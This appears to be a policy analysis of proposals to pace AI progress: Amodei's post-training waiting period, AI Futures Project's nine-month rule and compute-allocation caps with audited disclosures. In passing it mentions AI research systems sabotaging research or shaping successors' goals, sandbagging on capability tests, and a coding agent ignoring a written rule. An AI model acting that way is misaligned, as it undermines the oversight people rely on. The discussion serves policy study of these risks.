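In September 2026, Amodei mentioned a possible speed limit on recursive self-improvement as a subject for global discussions (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). By the end of November, he was asking for one in American law and trying a short version at Anthropic.

### Three versions of the rule

Anthropic will not apply "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for the first 14 days after training, according to the wording quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei calls this waiting period an experiment. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the exemption is for models the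 company has already confirmed are safe to use internally. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

The legal version of the waiting period would bar companies from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. It would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. In that passage, Amodei does not specify how much greater the capabilities must be or when the period would start.

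In August, AI Futures Project had proposed a much stricter rule, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist with AI research. The group would prefer exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Nine months is its best guess for the waiting period. It also suggests a more complicated alternative, which would set a maximum score on a capability index for any model used in AI research.

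Both of Amodei's versions require somebody to decide which new models are enough of an advance to count. The nine-month rule makes every model wait, so nobody has to make that decision.

A wait as long as nine months would also mean that customers often got a model before its maker's own researchers could use it to build the next one. AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because society would have more time to respond. The rule would also delay the point at which the AI systems doing research become capable enough to sabotage that research, or to shape the next model's goals to match their own.

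### How much time a wait gains

Suppose the old model does research at speed a and the new one at speed b, and the next generation needs an amount of work W. With no wait, the new model does all of it in W/b days. With a wait of d days, the old model first completes an amount ad, and the new one then does the rest at speed b. The total time is d + (W − ad)/b, and subtracting W/b leaves:

delay = d(1 − a/b)

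If the new model is 1.5 times as fast as the old one (b = 1.5a), a 14-day wait delays the next generation by about 5 days, and a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, delays it by 25. The delay is shorter than the wait because the old model keeps working and does two-thirds of the work the new model would have done in that time.

The delay grows with the difference in speed between the two models but never exceeds the wait itself. A 75-day wait would cause a delay of less than 4 days if the new model were only 5% faster than the old one, and 50 days if it were three times as fast. AI Futures Project counts this in the rule's favour. People who doubt that self-improvement will ever be fast can accept the rule, because they would expect it to cause very little delay.

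The formula holds only if the old model is still working on the next generation when the wait ends. Suppose the old model could finish in 60 days and the new one in 40. With a 75-day wait, the old model would do all the work, and the delay would be 60 − 40 = 20 days. A longer wait would not delay that generation any further, though it would affect later ones.

The nine-month rule would usually work in this second way. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, so its researchers would always be several models behind. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. If Mythos had finished training by February, researchers could have started using it for AI research under the rule in about November, when Anthropic was already releasing version 5.2.

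The mathematician Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, and calculates that waiting 14 days at each generation would gain 84 days in total. This generously assumes that no research happens during the waits. If the old models kept working throughout and b = 1.5a, the six waits would gain only 28 days. Häggström argues that even 84 days is far too little, so the smaller figure strengthens his argument.

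Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. He looked at two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work:

| Wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
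| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland assumed the law took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The 14-day figures depend on Anthropic keeping to the rule throughout the takeoff period. He finds even the short wait "non-negligible" and thinks companies would benefit from the practice. In the same simulation, Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training gains only two or three days because other research continues, although he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

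### What a wait does to runaway growth

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article mostly hostile to him. He argues that the wait would stop the automation of AI research from accelerating out of control.

Let x(t) be the capability of AI at time t, and let its rate of growth depend on how capable it already is:

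x'(t) = x(t)^(1+e)

If e is zero, growth is exponential. If e is positive, each gain in capability speeds up growth more than proportionally, and x reaches infinity in a finite time. With x = 1 at the start, time in years and e = 0.5, this happens after two years. This is the kind of runaway growth that people fear from recursive self-improvement. In practice, chips, power or ideas would run short first, and whether e is positive at all is an open question.

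Now suppose that AI can contribute to research only after a wait of d. Growth then depends on how capable it was d years ago:

x'(t) = x(t − d)^(1+e)

In this version x is finite at every date. During the first waiting period, research relies on models that existed before it began, so capability grows at a limited rate and is still finite at the end. That in turn limits growth during the second period, and the same argument applies to every later one. Here are the two versions with e = 0.5 and a three-month wait, if capability was constant at 1 before the start:

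| Years from the start | Capability with no wait | Capability with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.6 |
| 2 | infinite | 9.9 |
| 2.5 | | 27 |
| 3 | | 107 |
| 3.5 | | 850 |

So the wait makes a very large difference by the end of the second year, but growth is still faster than exponential. Exponential growth would multiply capability by the same factor every half-year, whereas here the factor rises from 2.7 between years 2 and 2.5 to 8 between years 3 and 3.5. By then, capability more than triples within a single waiting period.

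Amodei is therefore right that a wait prevents the most extreme kind of runaway, at least in this equation. The comparison with a control rod is less accurate. A control rod absorbs neutrons, and if operators push it in far enough, each round of fission is smaller than the last and the reaction dies away. A fixed wait spaces the rounds further apart without making any of them smaller. It is more like a reactor's delayed neutrons, the small share that emerge seconds after the others, which slow the reaction enough for operators to control it but only with the help of the rods.

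The agency could slow self-improvement by extending the wait. If it kept all new models out of research indefinitely, researchers would have to keep using the same ones, and capability in the equation would rise in a straight line. The agency would have to act early, though, because in the example, capability would increase several-fold if it hesitated for a few months near the end.

The company would also have to learn enough during the wait to decide whether to extend it. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took 78 days, which is about as long as the wait Amodei wants in law, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Assessing a single model might take less time than assessing a whole company's research, as METR did, but 14 days looks short for anything beyond tests that the company has prepared in advance. OpenAI's July failures emerged only when staff used the model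 on long tasks, and using a model only for safety work for two weeks may not reveal how it behaves in other research.

### Cases that test the wording

Suppose a company improves a model in ten steps of 4%, none of them large enough to advance the frontier. The model ends up 48% better, about the same gain as in the example of b = 1.5a, without ever going through a waiting period. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed a waiting period, instead of with the previous update. Otherwise the law would gain less time than Lifland estimates, because he assumes it covers every update. The nine-month rule does not have this weakness, as long as an updated model counts as a new one.

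That condition also matters in a second case. A company could have its new model write solutions to hard programming problems, then train last year's model on them. The older model would pick up some of the newer one's skill and could go straight back to research. Anthropic's wording seems to forbid this, since writing the solutions is work aimed at improving a future model. Under the nine-month rule, whether this is allowed would depend on whether retraining restarts the waiting period. Retraining would have to restart it, or companies could easily get around the rule.

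A company could also get the solutions from outside. In its discussion of compute limits, AI Futures Project describes how a company could have another firm generate training data and send it back, or could train on records of its customers' use. It proposes that companies agree to do neither. The nine-month rule would need the same ban, because customers would often have the new model months before the company's researchers could use it. A ban on getting data from outside would not stop companies from generating a large stock of their own before the law took effect.

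Safety work is harder to separate from capabilities work. If a new model finds a fault in a training task, such as a reward for cheating, fixing it makes the next model more honest and probably more capable. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two. If exempt work by the new model adds a fifth to the old model's research speed, the speed during the wait rises from a to 1.2a. With b = 1.5a, a 75-day wait then delays research by 15 days instead of 25, and a 14-day wait delays it by less than 3.

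Without an exemption for safety research, the waiting period would delay the very work it is meant to help. AI Futures Project suggests one compromise, which is to allow AI-assisted safety research only on a set share of compute and require the company to publish the results, so that rivals would share any gain in capability.

The last problem is defining when training ends. Anthropic's rule covers the first 14 days "after training", so on a literal reading it doesn't cover a model that is still in training. A company could keep a run open for months, save copies of the model along the way and use them for research. Under the nine-month rule, the company would gain nothing by keeping the run open, because a model qualifies only once it has finished training. Amodei's rule would work in the same way if it barred research use until 14 days after training ends. But if every later adjustment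 restarted the waiting period, a company that corrected a safety fault would have to wait again, and might leave the fault alone to avoid the delay.

The opposite way to game the rule is to start the waiting period as early as possible. Companies already test a model before they use it widely. If the tests take 10 days and count towards the 14-day wait, the rule adds only 4 days. If Anthropic's recent postponement of one model's full internal deployment lasts longer than two weeks, the rule may not delay that model any further.

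### Who checks, and who decides

Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company keeps to the 14 days. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but he does not promise that anyone will check the dates, log which jobs used the new model, or publish the log. The blogger has seen one of his own coding agents twice ignore a rule written in capitals, and he trusts only rules that software enforces. That standard seems fair here and not difficult to meet. A company could block research jobs from calling the new model until the wait is over, and let an evaluator inspect the records. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could also learn, with some trial and error, to recognise AI research from a model's activity.

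Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". thezvi agrees, but doubts what he takes to be the essay's premise, that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out that it can't and then stop. The waiting period depends on the same premise, because two weeks or three months of study are useful only if researchers can find the important problems in that time and the company responds to them.

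Häggström and Lifland mainly fault Amodei for asking for too little. Lifland supports a law requiring a 60-to-90-day wait as a first step and would make the wait longer, but he would rather pause AI research as soon as possible. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delaying it, whatever others do.

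Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks Anthropic can influence competitors by example. He asks new employees who joined because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. A 14-day wait could spread this way, though slowly compared with the pace of progress he describes.

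Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the voluntary wait short. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic alone waited 75 days and b = 1.5a, it would lose 25 days per generation, and a three-month lead would be gone within four generations. With a 14-day wait, the lead would last about 19 generations.

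Most of the objections from industry are about power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Amodei does want decisions to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that they are not arbitrary or secret. However, he mentions no limit on how long the agency could extend the waiting period. The agency could therefore turn a wait into a ban, which may be necessary in a real emergency but gives Le Pogam good reason to worry.

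Le Pogam also argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches similarly argues that Anthropic can easily afford evaluators, government tests and a long wait after raising more than $81 billion on the stock market, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. This objection is stronger against the tests and evaluators than against the wait, which requires little more than record-keeping and would not apply to a company still well below the frontier.

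Others accuse Anthropic of trying to hold back its rivals. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker claims that Anthropic fell behind schedule and now wants competitors to wait for it to catch up. But if every company waits equally long and gains about as much from its new models, all of them lose about the same number of days and stay in the same order. A company could catch up only if the rule did not apply to it, because it was below the frontier or, like the Chinese developers, outside American law.

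Amodei's September essay had already drawn broader complaints. Mark Zuckerberg said that companies should police themselves without seeking permission or forming a cartel, and David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, said that if Amodei really believed AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Neither complaint is about the effects of a waiting period.

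The proposal is also far from becoming law. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei names no bill text, sponsor or committee for it. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, gave officials much narrower powers to halt a model. A halt would require a request from the Commerce Department, approval from a federal judge, and an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

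## Limits on the compute used for capabilities research

Under a compute limit, a company's researchers may use any model they have, including the newest, but with fewer chips they can run fewer copies of it and test fewer of its ideas. A waiting period instead keeps the newest model from researchers without reducing the number of chips they can use.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, counts these rules among "input limits" and thinks they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Even some of Amodei's critics like the idea. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and David Sacks wants companies to use more of their compute for products and less for a process they might not be able to control. Leicht also warns that input limits look fairly easy to game. How easy depends a lot on the specific limit.

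### Four limits that people confuse

| Limit | What it restrains | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute threshold | Any single training run above a set number of operations | Smaller runs, however many, and experiments |
| Cap on total chips | Everything the company does with compute | How the company divides its chips between uses |
| Compute allocation cap | The share of compute for capabilities research | The total number of chips, and the division of the rest |
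| Minimum shares for customers or safety work | Whatever is left over for other uses | The total number of chips, and what the company does with the remainder |

Anthropic's June 2026 framework for AI legislation includes a training compute threshold, but only to help determine which companies would have to publish risk reports and hire an independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants to move to capability criteria eventually, because it expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall.

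Suppose a law banned any training run above 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip does very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a company with 100,000 of them would reach that limit in about three days. It could do about 120 runs of nearly that size every year without breaking the law.

Most experiments use small models and would fall far below the threshold. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Much of its compute goes to having the model attempt tasks, which is technically inference (running a model) rather than training, and a company can keep adding rounds to an existing model. A carefully written law could count the attempts and add up the rounds, but it would still miss the small experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a rule that limited only the size of training runs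 might have done little to prevent that acceleration.

A cap on total chips is harder to evade but much less precise. If a company with 100,000 chips uses 64,000 of them for capabilities research and the government halves its total, the company could still put all 50,000 remaining chips into research and turn its customers away. That would ruin its revenue, but a company that thought it was close to a decisive lead might do it anyway. The two limits on shares of compute avoid this problem because they restrict how the company divides its chips.

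### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed two minimums for how companies use their compute, as an alternative to its nine-month waiting period. Each frontier company would, for example, use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. It could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. Either minimum alone could slow capabilities research if it were high enough, but the group combines them so that companies keep earning money and safety research gets a good part of the compute freed from capabilities research.

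The group expects the real figure for capabilities to be above 5%, because safety research often makes models more capable too. In its simulation, the group counts this as another 5%, for a total of 10%.

With a customer minimum of 100%, the rule becomes a pause, because a company would have to leave idle any chips its customers didn't need. Even then, a company could stockpile training data beforehand, as it could before a waiting period, and its staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run. AI Futures Project sees this version as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Leicht expects politicians to turn to this sort of measure if a crisis comes and nobody has prepared anything more refined.

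Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check that the customer traffic is real and that companies obey the ban on training with customers' data and on buying AI-generated data from other firms. The group thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient if the penalties were harsh enough.

The government would measure capability, for example with the Epoch index, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or needlessly slow. This would give companies a reason to make their models underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect it. The auditors could train a model briefly on AI research tasks to bring out abilities it had not shown, and have AI auditors search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to score low.

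### Verified compute allocation disclosures

None of these shares means much unless somebody outside the company knows how it uses its chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published by AI Futures Project in November, propose that companies regularly disclose this and that an independent auditor verify it. They call the scheme Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, or VCAD. A company would:

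1. Log every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it used and details such as who ran it, on which type of chip, with which model and data, and whether the output feeds into training.
2. Convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. Classify each workload as capabilities or non-capabilities work, using a mixture of AI and human judgement.
4. Estimate how much compute is idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that are not yet in use.
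5. Publish the share that goes to each use, for the auditor to verify.

Converting to H100-equivalents prevents a company from understating research's share of compute by giving its researchers the newest chips. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips that each do three times as much work, and it gives all the newer chips to its researchers. Research then has 25% of the chips (20,000 of 80,000) but 50% of the compute (60,000 of 120,000 H100-equivalents). A single conversion rate will never be exact, because some chips are better suited to training and others to serving customers, and a company could exploit the difference when deciding which chips to assign to research.

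Idle machines can distort the figures in two ways. If the cap is a share of all chips, a company can raise its research allowance by counting chips it has bought but not switched on. It could also secretly run experiments on machines it reports as idle. An auditor could begin by comparing the log with the number of chips. A company with 100,000 identical chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 7% are idle, the hours in the log should add up to about 67 million. If the total is only 60 million, the missing hours equal nearly 10,000 chips running all month, and the company would need to explain the gap. The auditor would also need the purchase and rental contracts, since this comparison would miss chips that the company never declared.

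The August proposal's minimums of 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research also leave too little room for idle machines. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of compute is idle, which would bring the total to 102%. A regulator would have to leave idle machines out of the calculation or set lower minimums.

A company could start publishing its allocation before any law required it. Larsen and Dean hope that competitors and the public could then trust a company that claims to be slowing down, and that others would follow. A later law could build on a procedure that companies had already tested. Larsen and Dean published the proposal quickly because they think the situation is urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

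### Moving compute from 64 to 19 percent

The second part of Larsen and Dean's proposal moves compute away from capabilities research. Their example compares a company's allocation before and after:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
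| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The columns fall slightly short of 100%, presumably because of rounding.)

If the company has 100,000 chips, its capabilities researchers lose 45,000. About 32,000 of those go to serving customers, and roughly 7,000 each to the classifiers and to other research. The example expands every use except capabilities research and idle machines by the same factor, about 2.7, and so assumes that customers want that much more service. Safety research gains chips, but far fewer than it would under the August proposal, in which it would have at least 25,000.

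A stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, is the basis of Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that reallocation would gain a year.

A company under a cap on the share of its chips used for capabilities research can still increase that research by getting more chips. At 19%, the company would need about 337,000 chips to use 64,000 for capabilities research again. If its supply doubled every year, it would reach that total in 21 months. To hold research back for longer, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the number of chips used for capabilities research.

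### Work that serves both purposes

Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities compute if its use improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This mainly covers compute used to run experiments on algorithms and data, generate or filter data, train more capable models, or use AI internally for any of these tasks. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot use its exempt compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities.

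Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, shows how hard it can be to keep to that line. Suppose a safety team spends March building a tool that reveals when a model is guessing instead of working out an answer. The company logs the team's 2,000 chips as non-capabilities research. In June, the training team uses the tool to remove tasks that reward guessing, and the next model learns faster. Nobody misreported anything in March, but the work turned out to help capabilities. If the company was already using its full 19%, reclassifying the safety team's chips would raise its March share to 21%, over the limit.

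It seems fairer to count further work on the tool as capabilities research from June, as long as auditors watch for teams that pass ideas across on purpose. But the interpretability team would then compete with capabilities researchers for the same 19,000 chips, and the company might cut the safety research that was most useful in practice.

Larsen and Dean separate out the customer traffic that feeds back into training, directly or after paraphrasing, and put it at 2% in their example. But when a chip answers a customer, the company may not yet know whether it will train on the conversation, so the auditor would have to trace the training data back to the log months later. Chip-hours are also a poor measure of the data's value. A few thousand conversations in which engineers correct the model's code might teach it more than millions of requests for recipes, while using almost no compute.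 Moving chips to customer use also gives the company more conversations to choose from. For customer traffic, the August proposal's flat ban on training with customer data is cruder than Larsen and Dean's approach but probably safer.

A coding agent can do both safety and capabilities work within an hour. It might repair the software for a safety test and then speed up the program that feeds data to the chips during training. The company would log transcripts, so an AI classifier could use them to divide the agent's time between the two. If 6,000 chips run coding agents and 40% of their work is for safety, the company would count 3,600 chips toward capabilities research. But if most of the safety team's software is also useful for training, a strict auditor might count nearly all 6,000. The two counts would differ by about 2,400 chips, or an eighth of the company's allowance under the 19%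 cap. With thousands of such jobs a day, the AI would classify most of them, so an auditor would need to test it on jobs that people had labelled independently.

### How publication might deter disguise

The August proposal avoids most of this sorting. AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety research from capabilities research, because the company knows far more about the work. Like the group's compromise for waiting periods, the proposal relies on publication. Companies would publish the results and code from all the compute that counts towards the safety minimum. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. Publication would also make serious violations easy to notice.

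This is a good argument about companies that mainly want to stay ahead of each other. It is weaker if a company can use a result for months before publishing it, or if the result only works with the company's own secret design. AI Futures Project would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask auditors to approve other redactions. The auditors would see the full records and would be told to make sure any capabilities progress was published. Even so, a company keeps any capabilities result it publishes, and other companies can then use it too, including foreign ones that the rule does not cover.

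Too much openness would also spoil some of the safety research. If a company had to publish everything, it would keep its best methods and production code out of the experiments, and the findings might not apply to the models it uses. The group would therefore begin with a safety minimum of about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. It would adjust the publication rules until the research seemed useful, then raise the minimum to about 25%.

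AI Futures Project considers one alternative to publication about as good. Companies would keep the research private, and auditors would confirm that it was safety work and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its frontier models. The regulator would adjust the minimum accordingly. This would again require the judgement that publication was supposed to replace, although an error would matter less if it only changed a percentage.

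### Reallocation after a risk threshold

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a version of pacing that would redirect companies' compute only when there is a specific reason to do so. The first step is to identify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crosses a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff away from those activities. The company could use these resources to widen the use of AI, by serving more customer demand and developing new applications, or to do research that makes further automation safer. That research could include work on society's defences, such as better protection against cyberattacks.

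Suppose the threshold concerned AI agents that choose and run their own experiments without a person's approval, and a company used 10,000 of its 64,000 capabilities research chips to run such agents. When the company crossed the threshold, it would move those 10,000 chips and keep using the other 54,000 as before. A 19% cap would take 45,000 chips away from capabilities research whether or not the company ran any such agents.

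The institute prefers a conditional limit because it thinks the evidence is still uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks showed a faster trend with its Mythos models, but as of August, independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. Advanced AI could also bring cures for diseases and economic growth, and the institute does not want to delay those for a danger that may never appear. Under its rule, AI could still improve much faster than today. The institute also hopes that people who disagree about how far automation will go could agree on a threshold, since those who doubt that a company will ever reach it would lose little by agreeing.

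But nobody has set the thresholds yet, and METR's wide range for the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that the thresholds would be hard to apply. The institute asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential. It recommends that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability, and that companies publish more about how far they have automated research. VCAD would supply part of that information. Auditors could read from the log how many chips AI agents were using for research, if it recorded which jobs the agents had started by themselves.

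AI Futures Project differs partly on timing. Its members are confident that strong limits would be good once AI fully automates coding, for which their median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strong limits today, but all want to try a moderate version immediately so that companies and government learn how to run one. They would start with a minimum of 5% to 20% of compute for safety research.

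### Why Amodei prefers capability thresholds

In September, Amodei suggested limiting compute for capabilities research as an alternative to blocking models whose safety had not kept up with their capability. By the end of November, he preferred blocking models. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Amodei preferred this because a capability threshold rewards a company for making its models safer, while a compute limit only slows it down. An agency would set the thresholds, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

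The less efficient design with readable reasoning, which AI Futures Project hopes a risk limit would encourage, illustrates his point. If it needs twice as many chips, a company limited to 19,000 research chips has a strong reason to avoid it. Under a capability threshold, however, using that design might allow the company to continue.

However, people can count chips, while they have no agreed measure of capability or safety. An agency could misjudge a dangerous model and allow it, whereas a compute limit slows all capabilities research without anyone having to identify the dangerous models. Larsen and Dean add that Amodei's approach would need reliable disclosures, because a company could apply the required safeguards on most of its chips, ignore them on the rest, and misreport what those were doing. The disclosures they propose would therefore be useful even if Congress chose Amodei's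 approach and never capped compute.

Parekh also sees a commercial difference. He writes that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, which matters to Nvidia and its investors. That is true of a cap on total chips, but under a 19% cap on the share of compute used for research, a company could keep buying chips, and every 100 it added would allow it 19 more for research.

A company can reallocate staff as well as compute. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work during its six-week delay, and is moving more than 100 others. A compute disclosure would not show staff moves in either direction.

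### Whether US law already allows a mandate

AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to pace development now, "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". It concedes that Congress may need to approve some of its proposals, as well as an agency with the power to compel audits. The claim is easier to defend if it refers to practical readiness rather than legal authority.

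The group mentions the Defense Production Act as one way to control the supply of compute. This 1950 law lets the President prioritise defence orders and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. The government could argue that data centres are such facilities. A company would reply that Congress wrote the Act to secure things the country needs for its defence, not to restrict research. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during a war. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. Limiting how the largest AI companies use their own chips would probably count as such a decision.

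On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department stretched an older power over computing by issuing a rule on overseas data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the department considered a similar measure in the mid-2000s, but its legal office decided it lacked the authority. With the new rule, the department now claims that authority.

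However, it applies only abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes it as requiring a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. It does not currently cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects the department to clarify this. An American company doing research on its own chips at home is even further from what export law is meant to control.

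Others who want limits are asking for new laws. Amodei wants Congress to act, and the Institute for Progress asks it to legislate even for transparency about automated research. This doesn't prove that existing law is insufficient, but it casts doubt on the claim that the government could act today, if that means issuing an order that would survive a court challenge. In practice, the President might not need such an order, because a company that depends on federal contracts and export licences could well comply with a request before its lawyers had finished reviewing it.

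Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. Any new federal law would still need the signature of President Trump, who has been sceptical of calls to slow down. AI Futures Project thinks state governments might be able to enforce some of its proposals instead.

A company can also cap its own research and publish the figures without waiting for others. Agreeing on a common cap with competitors is legally riskier. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, could apply to such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the firm considers government involvement important even for a voluntary limit.

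## How much a compute limit slows AI research

A cap on compute, whether voluntary or required by law, slows progress only to the extent that research depends on chips. A company could lose three-quarters of its research chips and barely slow down if its AI agents could find better training methods mostly by reasoning. But if every idea needed a large experiment, a thousand extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

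### Whether AI labour can replace chips

Economists call this a question of substitution, meaning how well more of one input makes up for less of another. Let L be the research labour of people and AI agents together, and C the compute for experiments. A common formula for research output R is

R = (½L^r + ½C^r)^(1/r)

where r is a number below 1. Economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). If chips become 1% dearer relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of labour to chips by σ%. Labour and chips are poor substitutes if σ is below 1 and good ones if it is above 1.

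Suppose labour, compute and output all start at 1. AI then multiplies labour by 10 or 100, and a cap may cut experimental compute to a quarter:

| Labour | Compute | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | ¼ | 0.49 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | ¼ | 0.50 | 5 | 28 |

If labour substitutes poorly for compute, the cap pushes output below its starting level, and even 100 times the labour does not restore it. If labour substitutes well, the cap reduces output by 23% when labour is 10 times its old level and by only 9% when it is 100 times. In that case, a cap would have less effect as AI labour became more abundant.

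But AI labour also runs on chips, and Larsen and Dean's cap covers both those chips and the ones used for experiments. If agents did nearly all the research, cutting these chips to a quarter would cut both labour and experimental compute to a quarter, and in this formula output would also fall to a quarter, whatever σ is. That is a good reason to count agents under the cap. But the cut in labour wouldn't last long, because a better model can do more research on the same chips, so labour would grow again while experimental compute stayed fixed.

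In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. Staff and chips looked like good substitutes in a calculation using total research compute, but like complements, needed in roughly fixed proportions, in one that allowed for experiments that must grow along with frontier models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. Data from a few companies may never settle the question, because staff and chips have both grown two- or threefold a year and one has rarely become abundant without the other.

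A company could settle more of this with an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to be informative. In the formula above, doubling labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and managers' guesses are hardly precise enough to distinguish the two cases. Asking about ten times the labour would distinguish them far better.

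Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied whether better algorithms are useful without more compute to run them on. They estimated that improvements in pre-training methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. Over five years, those rates compound to an 8-fold gain at small scale and a 98-fold gain at frontier scale. If they are right, a company that could train only small models would gain much less from its researchers' ideas.

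Their estimates cover only pre-training, and only the methods that researchers looked for. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. Under a cap, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that help small models.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This suggests that OpenAI found experiments valuable enough to give them most of its research chips. But in July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company did not say how large the share had become, but it evidently now considered agents a better use of some chips than more experiments.

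METR found that a shortage of compute looked unlikely to stop Anthropic's acceleration within 12 months. But Anthropic's supply of chips is growing quickly, and research that depends heavily on chips could still speed up while that supply grows. The finding therefore does not settle the debate over how much a compute limit would slow research.

### Whether progress already sustains itself

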